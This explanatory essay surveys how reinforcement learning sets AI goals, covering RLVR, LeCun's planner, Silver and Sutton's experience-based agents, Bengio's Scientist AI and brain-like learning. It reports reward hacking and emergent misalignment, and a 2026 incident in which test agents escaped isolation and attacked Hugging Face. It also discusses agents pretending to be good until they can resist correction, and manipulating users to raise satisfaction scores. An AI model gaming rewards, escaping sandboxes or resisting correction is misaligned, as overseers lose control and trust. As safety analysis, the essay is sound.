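Yue and colleagues repeatedly found that RLVR models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On a benchmark called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. RLVR training made the models more reliable but reduced the variety of problems they could solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new ways of reasoning.

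Luck probably explains few of the correct answers, although a model with 128 attempts will sometimes guess the right number. Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning for the hardest problems they solved in a set of school-level word problems. The base model and the RLVR model had each solved 25 of these, with at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 and 23 of them respectively. On a much harder competition, the base model had valid reasoning for five out of six problems and the RLVR model for four out of six. These samples are small, but luck is also unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program had to pass a whole set of tests.

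*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disagrees. It counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and reports that by this standard RLVR helps regardless of the number of attempts. This stricter measure seems better for mathematics, but it assumes that the written reasoning produced the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure this, so a model can write sound steps that have little to do with how it reached its conclusion.

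*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers an explanation for why RLVR often adds so little. The model learns from its own successful attempts, so it learns nothing from a problem it never solves. If it would solve a problem once in 10,000 tries and gets 16 tries in training, it has about a 0.16% chance of producing a success to reinforce. The paper's remedy is a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. By practicing on problems it can already solve some of the time, the model can become able to solve slightly harder ones often enough to learn from them.

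If that works, selecting abilities starts to become harder to distinguish from adding them. Ten stages of training, each making the next skill 30 times as likely, would add 49 bits in total. Other results are mixed. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites evidence from Morris and others that RLVR mainly activates or rearranges existing abilities. Marks and colleagues mention one study in which LLMs struggled to learn unfamiliar kinds of encryption, and another in which small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch.

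Yue and colleagues probably described the ordinary RLVR of early 2025 correctly, but treating their result as a permanent limit would be a mistake. They call for larger-scale RL and for training in which the model interacts with an environment over many turns, as agents now do. Outsiders can't repeat the test on the strongest closed models, because the companies don't release the base versions.

### How much RL do developers use?

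No leading developer seems to have published what share of its training computation went to RL in 2026. Andrej Karpathy has said that RLVR took over computing power meant for pretraining, which suggests that the share has grown. Marks and colleagues say that post-training, the stages after pretraining, scaled up substantially during 2025. Olmo 3's developers still spent most of their training time on pretraining, but the biggest companies may differ.

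Even a precise figure for RL's share of computation wouldn't tell us how much a model learns from RL. Byrnes points out that RLVR uses most of its computation to generate attempts and makes relatively few changes to the weights. A pass-or-fail score also carries at most one bit of information about an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long, whereas pretraining corrects the network at every token. A company could therefore use half its computation for RL, and the model could still get far more than half of its knowledge from text. But as the eight-bit example showed, goals can depend on the part of training that provides little information.

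### When cheating pays

Byrnes thinks the danger comes from the behaviour RLVR selects for. Suppose that, of 100 samples of a base model's behaviour, 57 are nice and would stay nice if circumstances changed, 3 are nice only until betrayal would be advantageous, and 40 are rude or incoherent. Preference training removes the 40 but can't distinguish the 3 from the 57, because they look the same to raters. The ratio of reliably nice to treacherous samples therefore stays at 19 to 1. Since this ratio is favourable in human text, the resulting assistant is nearly always as decent as it seems. RLVR, by contrast, rewards any method that passes the check. Byrnes expects that to increase the treacherous share, and cites users' complaints that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier LLMs did.

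Some of that cheating comes from faulty training tasks. If a program's tests have a loophole, a model can earn full marks by exploiting it, which researchers call reward hacking. The boats that circled for points in OpenAI's racing game did the same. The problem is worse in an LLM because the habit can spread to other behavior. Anthropic researchers described this in November 2025 in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* ("production" RL is the kind used to train real products). Betley's team chose the bad examples themselves, whereas a model in RL can discover cheating on its own.

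*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduces the effect and tests ways to prevent it. Misalignment scores rose clearly at about the point in training when a model learned to reward hack, and runs in which the model never discovered the hack showed no such rise. Inoculation prompts, which presented the hacking as acceptable, lowered the scores to about the level of models that had never hacked. The persona account predicts this, because a model that has permission to hack is not cheating when it does so.

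Another of the paper's results fits less well. The researchers also trained a model on synthetic documents stating that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model then affirmed this claim far more often, including under hostile questioning and in debate, and judged its own hacks more favourably, but it still became misaligned when it learned to hack. Marks and colleagues had argued that facts about the Assistant can shape the character just as examples of its conduct do. They cite a model that read that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German, and then did so itself when told to be Pangolin. Evidently a model can hold a belief firmly enough to defend it in an argument without the belief determining what it learns from its own conduct.

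### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of many AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their motives matter here because the agents came from a leading developer and, as far as is known, nobody had trained them to misbehave for an experiment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway.

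This looks much like the score-seeking that Redwood Research describes, and explaining it doesn't require hostility to Hugging Face or a long-standing plan for power. But some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the group, which makes little sense for a system that cares only about its own score. They may have wanted passing scores for agents in general, or they may have slipped into a familiar human role, the loyal member of a team that has decided the exam is unfair.

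METR's judgement about motives is uncertain. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also relied on the written reasoning of the agents under investigation, which may leave out part of what drove the behaviour. Earlier incidents during training were outside the investigation's scope, so the investigators couldn't establish whether training had taught the agents to act this way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to examine this by trying to trace misbehaviour to particular RL runs.

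### How long the character lasts

RL can produce goals without a human persona, as it does in a chess program trained from random weights. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse the personas an LLM already has for as long as these are an easy way to earn the reward, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. They say they did not notice personas becoming a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, although they call this an intuitive impression and say it could change.

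A commenter on the forum version, drawing on the forecast *AI 2027*, expects RL to distort the existing character instead of replacing it. In that scenario, a model starts out as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Training on long tasks gradually changes its meaning of "honest", so that a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie. The model gathers resources at first to help people, then, after enough training, out of habit. Asked whether the result would still be the Assistant, the commenter said yes, but that the word becomes increasingly misleading as the system stops resembling anyone in the training text.

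*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. No base model's training data describes a real superintelligence, so a network that RL makes superintelligent will have to extrapolate what its kindly character would want in situations that no person has ever understood. People who became much wiser would also have to extrapolate, but they would do so by living and reflecting, whereas the model would do so while solving maths and programming problems for reward. The author sees no reason why these two processes should lead to the same values.

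One reply is that the model would never reach a single moment when it has to guess what a superintelligence wants, because it would keep the motives it had the day before. On this view, a model that turned on people after gaining power would have been hiding its dislike of them all along. That seems right about sudden changes, but it is less reassuring about gradual ones like those in *AI 2027*, where each day's motives are nearly the same as the previous day's. Another commenter, replying to Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, suggested that RL might make an LLM pursue outcomes with determination, but that its goals would still be human-like because of what it was built from.

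Whether a model keeps a human-like character through RL training could depend on the work it is trained to do. A model trained on customer service and legal research can keep behaving like a capable person, because capable people do those jobs. Marks and colleagues think a model is more likely to lose this character when it is trained on work that no person has ever done, such as interpreting raw genomic data or directly running hundreds of factories at once.

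## What would set the goals of systems that plan or learn from their own experience?

An LLM picks up its first goals from the people whose text it learned to predict. A system that plans with a world model, or that learns everything by trial and error, doesn't get goals this way, so its designers have to supply them. Yann LeCun would build the goal into a cost function that the system tries to keep low. David Silver and Richard Sutton, another leading RL researcher, would use a reward that comes from the world and that users can adjust. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, instead proposes a system with no goals of its own.

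### LeCun's planner

LeCun (2022) described his design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which he calls a position paper. A perception module turns sensor readings into a state s, a list of numbers that describes the situation. A world model f predicts the state that would follow each possible action. A cost module gives every state a single number, which LeCun's 2022 slides label "discomfort", and the system looks for the series of actions with the lowest total:

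minimise Σ C(s_t) over the actions a_t, where s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)

Suppose a robot is carrying soup to a table. Its world model predicts that it will trip on the direct route and use extra battery power on the long way round. Tripping has a cost of 9 and the extra battery use a cost of 2, so the robot goes the long way, even if nobody has ever shown it either route. If its designers had given a fall a cost of only 1, the robot with the same world model would have taken the direct route and tripped, because the goal is entirely in C.

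LeCun splits C into two parts. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the intrinsic cost measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the robot or the violation of a hard-coded rule, and it never changes. The critic is a network that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The planner needs a critic because it can look only a limited number of steps ahead. A robot that planned ten seconds ahead would find no cost in leaving its charger with an almost empty battery, unless its critic had learned to predict the later cost.

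LeCun's preferred world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess how every leaf on a tree will move. A JEPA instead has an encoder, which turns each frame x into a shorter list of numbers, and it learns to predict the encoder's output for the next frame:

loss = ‖f(Enc(x_t), a_t) − Enc(x_{t+1})‖²

The encoder can then discard the leaves and keep the position of the robot's hand. An encoder that gave the same output for every frame would make this loss zero but be useless, so designers add something to prevent this. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) makes the outputs follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction.

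The best-known test on real robots used Meta's V-JEPA 2. TuttoTech's *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) reports that this 1.2-billion-parameter model learned from over a million hours of video and a million images. Researchers then trained a version that takes actions into account, V-JEPA 2-AC, on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It controlled robot arms in two laboratories where the team had collected no training data, and completed 65% to 80% of tasks that involved picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. The laboratories were controlled settings and the training included recordings of other robots, but 62 hours is very little robot experience for that result.

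*World Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the arms needed no task-specific training or reward, but *V-JEPA 2* (2025) specifies that the system planned towards subgoals it was given. The researchers supplied pictures of the result they wanted, and C was the distance between the predicted state and the state in the picture. The experiment is good evidence that a JEPA can guide a real robot, but it did not use LeCun's intrinsic cost or his critic, so it provides no evidence about them.

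More recent systems plan better. H-JEPA, which TuttoTech also describes, stacks several world models that predict different distances ahead. The top one plans towards the final goal, and its predictions become subgoals for the level below, so people no longer have to supply the intermediate pictures. Balestriero's LeWAM learns a world model together with a network that proposes actions. Its success rate was 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, up from 28.6% for earlier JEPA planners, and 46.2% on long tasks, up from 10.9%.

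Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) covers a preprint by Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku about working out what would have happened if a system had acted differently. For example, if an unknown current pushes a boat off course, where would the boat have ended up on another heading in the same current? They prove that a model trained only on what did happen can't answer this by itself, however much data it has. Their method also uses the observed result, and in four physics simulators it raised R², a standard measure of accuracy, from 38–46% to 86–96%. A robot could use this to tell a bad decision from bad luck. These advances all improve f or the search, but none of them helps a designer decide what C should be.

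### Would built-in costs keep it under control?

LeCun says his architecture would be controllable and steerable, and there is a reasonable case for this. The goal is separate from the system's knowledge, so a designer can read it and change it without retraining the world model. For example, someone can give V-JEPA 2-AC a new task by giving it a picture of the desired result. A planner can also check every plan against a hard-coded rule before it acts, whereas training can only make an LLM likely to refuse a bad request. LeCun adds that the intrinsic cost must stay fixed, so that learning can't make the system's behaviour drift.

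Steven Byrnes replies in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost. Making the cost immutable helps only if its designers specify it well, and LeCun's paper offers a few brief suggestions and no code. Some of the drives it suggests, which include hunger, pain and curiosity, look harmful. A robot that minimised hunger, and predicted that its owners might not recharge it, would have a reason to secure its own power supply. A curious robot would have a reason to get out of any job that had become dull.

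This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give a system the same reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and stop people from changing its goals. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". Byrnes argues that removing the three drives wouldn't solve the problem, because the system may need curiosity to learn and because a wish to design a better solar cell would have similar effects. He acknowledges that people feel hunger and pain and are often excellent colleagues, but he says most people also value kindness for its own sake, and a robot won't unless its designers find a way to make it do so.

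A robot vacuum cleaner already seeks its charger without threatening anyone, so the argument applies only to systems that can plan around people. LeCun hopes to build systems with human-level intelligence, which could plan in this way. He remains sceptical that AI will threaten humanity, and Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports him telling an audience in Paris that LLMs are too limited to do so. Even if he is right about LLMs, their limits are no reason to think that the design he expects to overcome them would be safe.

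Training a world model on a million hours of video, much of it showing people, wouldn't by itself give the system human values, because the video trains f and not C. Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man called Ahmed stand in a queue and then get ice cream. An observer learns that queueing leads to ice cream and that Ahmed wanted some, but neither fact makes the observer want ice cream. Unlike an LLM's predictions about people, a JEPA planner's don't turn into its own behaviour.

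### What happens to "the human is happy"

LeCun suggests, among other things, a drive that makes nearby people's joy rewarding and their pain unpleasant. His paper doesn't explain how to build one, so Byrnes tries to fill in the details. In his version, engineers would record video from the robot's cameras and pay people to score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy, whether one of them is praising the robot and whether one is in pain. They would then train a network to predict a weighted average of the scores, freeze its weights and put it in the intrinsic cost.

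This network might work very well on everyday scenes, giving a birthday party a high score and a crying child a low one. But the planner uses it to choose among scenes the robot could bring about, and many of those are nothing like the training video. Byrnes imagines people strapped into beds on a permanent heroin drip, who keep thanking the robot for it. The network might give this scene a high score because the people show joy and are in no pain. The robot might also make films of happy people and find that some odd texture in the picture pushes the score higher than any real person's happiness could.

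A calculation with invented numbers shows how this depends on the strength of the search. Suppose the real happiness produced by plans follows a bell curve with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. The network's error has a spread of 0.5 for ordinary plans, but for one plan in 10,000, the outcome is so unlike the training video that the error has a spread of 5. The planner always picks the plan with the highest score.

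| Plans compared | Typical winner | Its score | Real happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | An ordinary plan | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 million | A strange plan | 12.8 | 0.5 |

The weaker planner does well, because it rarely comes across a strange plan and small errors do little harm. The stronger one compares about 100 strange plans and picks the one the network overrates most. It rejects an ordinary plan that would have produced real happiness of about 4.3, because that plan scores only 5.4. These figures assume that strange plans are no worse than ordinary ones on average, though the heroin drip would be worse. So a designer who tested the network with a weak planner would get good results and have little warning of what a stronger one would choose.

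Designers could limit the search to actions like those in recorded demonstrations. LeWAM does this to a small extent, using a learned distribution of actions to select which ones to evaluate. But the limit also rules out inventive plans, which are much of the reason for building a planner.

Developers of LLMs have the same problem with their reward models, and they deal with it by penalising the LLM for moving too far from its pretrained behaviour. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes says that without this penalty, the LLM finds the reward model's mistakes and may end up printing "bean bean bean", which is useless but harmless. He thinks a system whose abilities come from RL and planning would instead stay competent and use its competence to pursue whatever the faulty reward favoured.

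LeCun's cost module reads the abstract state s, not raw video, so an odd texture might never reach it. That would help with the films but not with the heroin, because a good encoder would represent the happy faces correctly. Reading s also creates a problem, because the world model keeps learning, and the numbers in s can change meaning while the frozen network still interprets them the old way. The critic must also estimate the cost of futures unlike anything the system has experienced, which adds more errors for the search to find.

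### AlphaZero and the era of experience

Silver and Sutton start from a system that did become superhuman without imitating people. AlphaZero, which Silver helped to create, began with the rules of a board game and a network with random weights. For each position, the network gives a probability p to every legal move and a value v, its forecast of the final result. A search uses both to explore possible continuations and produces better move probabilities, π. After the game ends with result z (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), training reduces

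(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a)

The first term pulls the forecast, v, towards the real result, z. The second pulls the network's first guess towards the move probabilities that the search produced, so the next search starts from a better guess. Human preferences enter only through z. But during a game the program uses v, a learned estimate of z, to choose its moves, much as LeCun's planner would rely on its critic.

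In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect future AI systems to learn mostly from their own experience, because human data can't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. They point out that AlphaZero found new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. They also cite AlphaProof, which started with around 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians, generated 100 million more by working with a proof-checking program, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

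Chess and formal proof are unusually favourable cases because the rules define success exactly and the only possible actions are moves or lines of a proof. AlphaZero can't win by interfering with its opponent outside the game. Silver and Sutton accept that earlier RL systems never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones in the real world. They propose using "grounded rewards", which measure the consequences of an action. For example, an expert who reads a new cake recipe may dismiss an idea that would have worked, but someone who eats the cake can say whether it was good. Other possible signals include heart rate, exam results, profit, "likes" and the level of carbon dioxide in the air.

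They note that one could build a separate agent to maximise each of these signals. Since nobody would want an assistant that cared only about step counts, they suggest that a network should combine the signals to suit the user. One simple version is a weighted sum of the measurements g:

r = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + … + w_n g_n

The network puts weight on heart rate, sleep and steps if the user asks to get fitter, or on exam marks if the user wants to learn Spanish. The agent learns to maximise the reward r, while the user's reported satisfaction gradually adjusts the weights. In this two-level process, a little human feedback directs a great deal of autonomous learning.

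*Welcome to the Era of Experience* allows some human data, for instance by letting an agent use an LLM while it plans. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, seems to want to avoid human data more completely. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's announcement, promises "No pre-training. No imitation." The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes Silver's aim of a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". But Kahn (2026) explains in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the agent learns to maximise a reward set by the person training it, so such a system would not discover its own reward.

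Sutton has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab. It aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton's lecture slides define an agent's goal entirely in terms of reward. That definition is convenient for mathematics, but it obscures the difference between the reward that designers write and the goal that the agent learns.

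### Two ways to get the wrong goal

In specification gaming, the reward function gives a high score to something the designers didn't want. The standard example is the circling boats in OpenAI's racing game. *Foom & Doom 2* mentions a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game forever to avoid losing. Reward hacking by LLMs is much the same. The remedy in each case is to change the reward or the environment. For example, the boats' designers could have given points for reaching markers along the course, or removed the targets.

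Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is right. The agent learns a goal that earns full reward in training but turns out to differ from the intended one when circumstances change. The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2021), which used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end.

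After the agents became good at the game, the researchers put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents often ran past it to the far wall, still dodging enemies as skilfully as before. Getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned identical rewards in every training level, so the reward hadn't favoured the intended goal, and more training of the same kind wouldn't have helped. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the end.

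A fairly small change to the training levels was enough to correct the problem. Di Langosco and colleagues trained further agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels, and found that the more levels had a randomly placed coin, the less often the agents went wrong. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and then spread the coins over the last 20% of each training level. Agents trained that way went for the coin wherever it was, including in parts of the level where they had never seen one.

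*CoinRun* reports success with an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without information about the reward there. Ordinary agents did 3.63% better than expected, but the paper cautions that this may only mean they had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

These repairs worked because the researchers already knew which two goals their agents might confuse, so they knew to move the coin. Di Langosco and colleagues also describe a maze experiment in which the agent's behavior is right or wrong depending on whether its designer meant it to collect lines or gems. An assistant that has always pleased its user by telling the truth might have learned to tell the truth, to please the user, or to do something else that nobody has thought to test.

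Continual learning would fix many such errors. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that people who work on LLMs worry too much about misgeneralisation because they imagine training a system and then freezing it. An agent that kept learning from reward would run past a few coins, earn nothing and change its behaviour. He thinks the problem remains serious when an agent takes an action it can't undo, such as editing its own reward function, because the correction would come too late. He thinks it also remains serious when an agent deliberately avoids an experience that would change what it wants, as when a person refuses to try an addictive drug and so never comes to crave it. If he is right, ordinary mistakes are less dangerous in a system that never stops learning than CoinRun suggests, but CoinRun provides little evidence about the most dangerous mistakes such a system could make.

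### Could users correct the reward in time?

Silver and Sutton expect trial and error to correct any mistakes in the reward. In their example, an agent starts making too many paperclips, people show concern, and the reward function changes before paperclip production uses up the Earth's resources. They compare this with an employer who changes a target after noticing that the staff are gaming it. They also accept that people would have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone over long periods, and that agents that no longer think in human terms would be harder to understand.

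In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes takes the original paper's examples and looks for the behaviour that would earn the highest reward. An agent that maximised the steps recorded by a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. An agent that maximised real steps could force its user to exercise by threatening to kill them. An agent with five years to raise a user's Spanish marks could copy itself, steal money to pay for tutors and research, or bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to manipulate or coerce the user into reporting satisfaction.

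In Byrnes's reading, the two-level scheme chooses among many possible sets of weights, perhaps with one weight for each of 100 measurements. If a powerful agent would do something terrible with every set, it hardly matters how well the scheme chooses. He calls this a "100-dimensional snake pit". The essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects more mildly that Silver and Sutton never explain which observations should become rewards or which signal should win when two conflict, as a user's sleep and her exam marks will in the week before an exam.

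Taken alone, the paint shaker example supports Silver and Sutton, because the user would notice the tracker in the shaker and complain, and the weights would change. Byrnes agrees that this kind of correction works now and expects it to keep working for a good while. Designers train an agent, see it do something silly, switch it off and change the reward. He thinks the method will eventually fail because a good enough planner would treat the coming correction as one more obstacle. The agent would have a reason to prevent the correction, since a version of itself with new weights would do worse as judged by its current weights. The easiest way to prevent it is to behave well until the designers can no longer make corrections.

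So the dispute is about whether agents will come to care about what users mean before they can outmanoeuvre them. Silver and Sutton give no strong reason to expect this. The experiments on boats and coins don't rule it out either, because none of those agents could represent the idea of a designer. Byrnes predicts that a future agent of this type that seems nice would almost certainly be pretending, which is more confident than such evidence allows. But it seems fair of him to ask for a specific reward function that people could examine for flaws, and the two-level sketch doesn't provide one.

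A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that companies may have to solve specification gaming anyway, because an agent that cheats at its work isn't worth much. Byrnes doubts that this would help for long, because ordinary correction can make an agent reliable enough to sell without making it care about anyone.

Designers could also reward only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, so that the agent gains nothing from a plan to take control. Some of Silver's former colleagues at Google DeepMind have studied a related method, MONA. They treat long-term strategies that people can't understand as a danger, while Silver and Sutton present them as a benefit. Byrnes suspects that both are right. He thinks that AGI will probably need long-term goals, and that those same goals would make it dangerous.

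Silver and Sutton also find reassurance in the fact that real experience takes time, which may slow an AI system's attempts to improve itself. A new drug, for example, still needs trials that nobody can finish overnight. This limit applies less to mathematics, programming or anything else a computer can simulate well. In its announcement, Sequoia describes Ineffable's system as learning "in a world built to teach it", and an artificial world can run as fast as the hardware allows.

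### A scientist with no goals

Bengio and his co-authors respond to these problems differently. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without trying to bring anything about. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give probabilities. In LeCun's terms, it is a world model with no cost function and no search for actions. It could help human scientists, check the plans of other AI systems, and assist with research on building smarter AI safely, a job that Bengio and his co-authors consider especially dangerous to give to agents.

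A system that only predicts can still influence the world, and training could reward it for doing so. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this month. If the system announces 5%, nothing changes, and its average penalty under the logarithmic rule used to train LLMs is about 0.20. If it announces 99%, depositors rush to withdraw money, the bank's chance of failing rises to 99%, and the average penalty falls to about 0.06. Training that scored the system only on the accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore favour the forecast that causes the bank to fail.

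Two of the paper's methods address this. One is to train the system on an objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world, so that no answer can improve its score by changing events. The other is to ask only counterfactual questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody ever saw the answer. These measures would remove the incentive in the example. Bengio and his co-authors claim only that their methods reduce the risk of agency emerging. A network that is good at predicting people and companies has to represent how they pursue goals, and those representations might begin to steer its answers.

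Using a Scientist AI to check other AIs brings back the problem of the happy human in a milder form, because someone has to define "harm" before the system can estimate how likely a plan is to cause it. The estimate would be used only to block plans, not to choose them, so an occasional error might do little damage. But an agent that kept proposing plans until one passed would in effect be searching for the checker's mistakes, and it would find far more of them in a million attempts than in a hundred.

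The people who use a Scientist AI could also turn it into an agent. A short program could list possible actions, use the Scientist AI to estimate how likely each one is to lead to a certain result, and carry out the most likely one. The combined system would be LeCun's planner with the Scientist AI as its world model, and its goal would be whatever result the programmer chose. A company with a very good predictor could make money by adding such a program, so keeping the system free of goals would depend on the company as well as the design.

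## How do brains differ from gradient-trained networks, and what does that do to motivation?

Steven Byrnes thinks LLMs will give way to "brain-like AGI", AI that uses the learning principles of the human brain. *Foom & Doom 2* describes it as a kind of reinforcement learning that plans with a learned world model. It would not be a copy of someone's brain running on a computer, and it would not necessarily have human desires. Byrnes expects its safety problems to be more like those of MuZero than those of an LLM. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned to predict games and used its predictions to choose moves.

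Brains and LLMs may both get most of their knowledge by predicting what comes next. But an LLM's predictions become its behaviour, whereas a person can predict exactly what a bully will say without any urge to say it. Human motives therefore need another explanation, and researchers disagree about what a machine would need to have similar ones.

### How errors reach the connections

Matthew Cobb, a historian of science, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like" artificial networks "at all". The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, interviewed by Middlebrooks (2024), said that transformers bear very little resemblance to anything he expects to find in the brain. But systems with different structures could still learn in similar ways, so it helps to compare how brains and artificial networks correct mistakes.

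Artificial networks use backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to find out how much each weight contributed. Take a network with just two connections in a row, with weights w_1 = 1 and w_2 = 2. An input of 1 produces 1 at the middle unit and 2 at the output. If the right answer is 2.1, the output is 0.1 too low. A small increase in w_1 has twice the effect of the same increase in w_2, because the second connection doubles it. Backpropagation therefore pushes the weights up in these proportions:

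w_1: 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2

w_2: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

The push on w_1 depends on the value of w_2, and in a deep network the push on an early weight depends on many later ones. A computer can calculate this push because it has all the weights in memory, but a synapse, the connection between two neurons, has no obvious access to the strengths of synapses further along.

Neuroscientists have therefore looked for local rules, which use only signals available at the synapse. The simplest is Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. On its own, this rule would strengthen both connections in the example whether the output was too low or too high.

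Predictive coding is a local rule that comes much closer to backpropagation. Each unit has an error signal, which is the difference between its activity and the activity that the previous unit predicts for it. During learning, the output is held at the right answer, 2.1, and the middle unit's activity x changes until the errors balance:

e_1 = x − w_1, e_2 = 2.1 − w_2 x, and x settles where e_1 = w_2 e_2

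In the example, x settles at 1.04, so e_1 is 0.04 and e_2 is 0.02. Each connection then changes in proportion to its own error times its incoming activity, which gives 0.04 for w_1 and about 0.021 for w_2. These changes are smaller than backpropagation's but have nearly the same two-to-one ratio. The match gets worse for large errors. If the right answer were 3, the ratio would be about 1.4 to 1.

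So a brain could approximate gradient learning with mostly local signals, but that doesn't show that any brain does. The middle unit in the example still needs a backward connection as strong as the forward one, and time to settle before the weights change. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that there are dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortex's six or so layers of neurons do, and that simulations based on these theories can do only toy tasks.

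### Data, energy and the genome

A person who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 130 million by age 18. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as many. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because the person also learns from seeing and touching things, and no 18-year-old knows as much law, medicine and programming as an LLM does. But these factors are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

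Brains also use very little energy. At about 20 watts, a common estimate, a brain uses around 3,200 kilowatt-hours in 18 years. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 700 watts would use that much in six months. Even at top speed, the chip would do less than a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4 in that time, though the amount it would do is close to what Byrnes guesses a brain-like AGI would need. The energy gap reflects differences in hardware more than in learning, since chips spend much of their energy moving numbers between memory and processor, while a synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it.

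A brain has no separate training period after which its connections freeze, but not all lasting change in a brain is learning. Byrnes makes this point in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, comparing some of these changes to the counters that track health and inventory in a video game. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, lists puberty, body fat and social dominance as things that change the strength of an animal's innate drives. A person's reward function can therefore change with age, whereas Yann LeCun wants the intrinsic cost in his design to stay fixed.

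The genome limits how much of a brain's design can be innate. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Even if the genome described nothing but the brain, it would have only one bit for roughly every 17,000 synapses. The genome can't list the strength of each synapse, so it must specify a way of growing and training them. In this respect, it is more like the code that defines and trains an LLM than like the LLM's weights.

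Byrnes takes this as evidence that intelligence has a fairly simple core. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* suggests that it doubled in size after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees because evolution added more units of the same design. But while the genome is too small to specify the brain's knowledge synapse by synapse, its 750 megabytes could hold code for many innate mechanisms, such as those for recognising faces or learning grammar.

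### Predicting brain activity from a model

Despite these differences, the internal activity of a trained network can help to predict activity in a brain. In a typical experiment, people read sentences in a scanner and an LLM processes the same sentences. Researchers then fit a weighted sum of the LLM's internal numbers to the signal at each place in the brain and test it on sentences they left out. The usual score is the share of variance explained:

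R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the measured signal, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average signal. Brain recordings are noisy, so researchers often divide R² by the highest score any model could reach. This can make the reported score much higher than the raw R². If only 40% of the variation would recur when someone reread the sentences, a model that explained 30% of the total variation would get an adjusted score of 75%.

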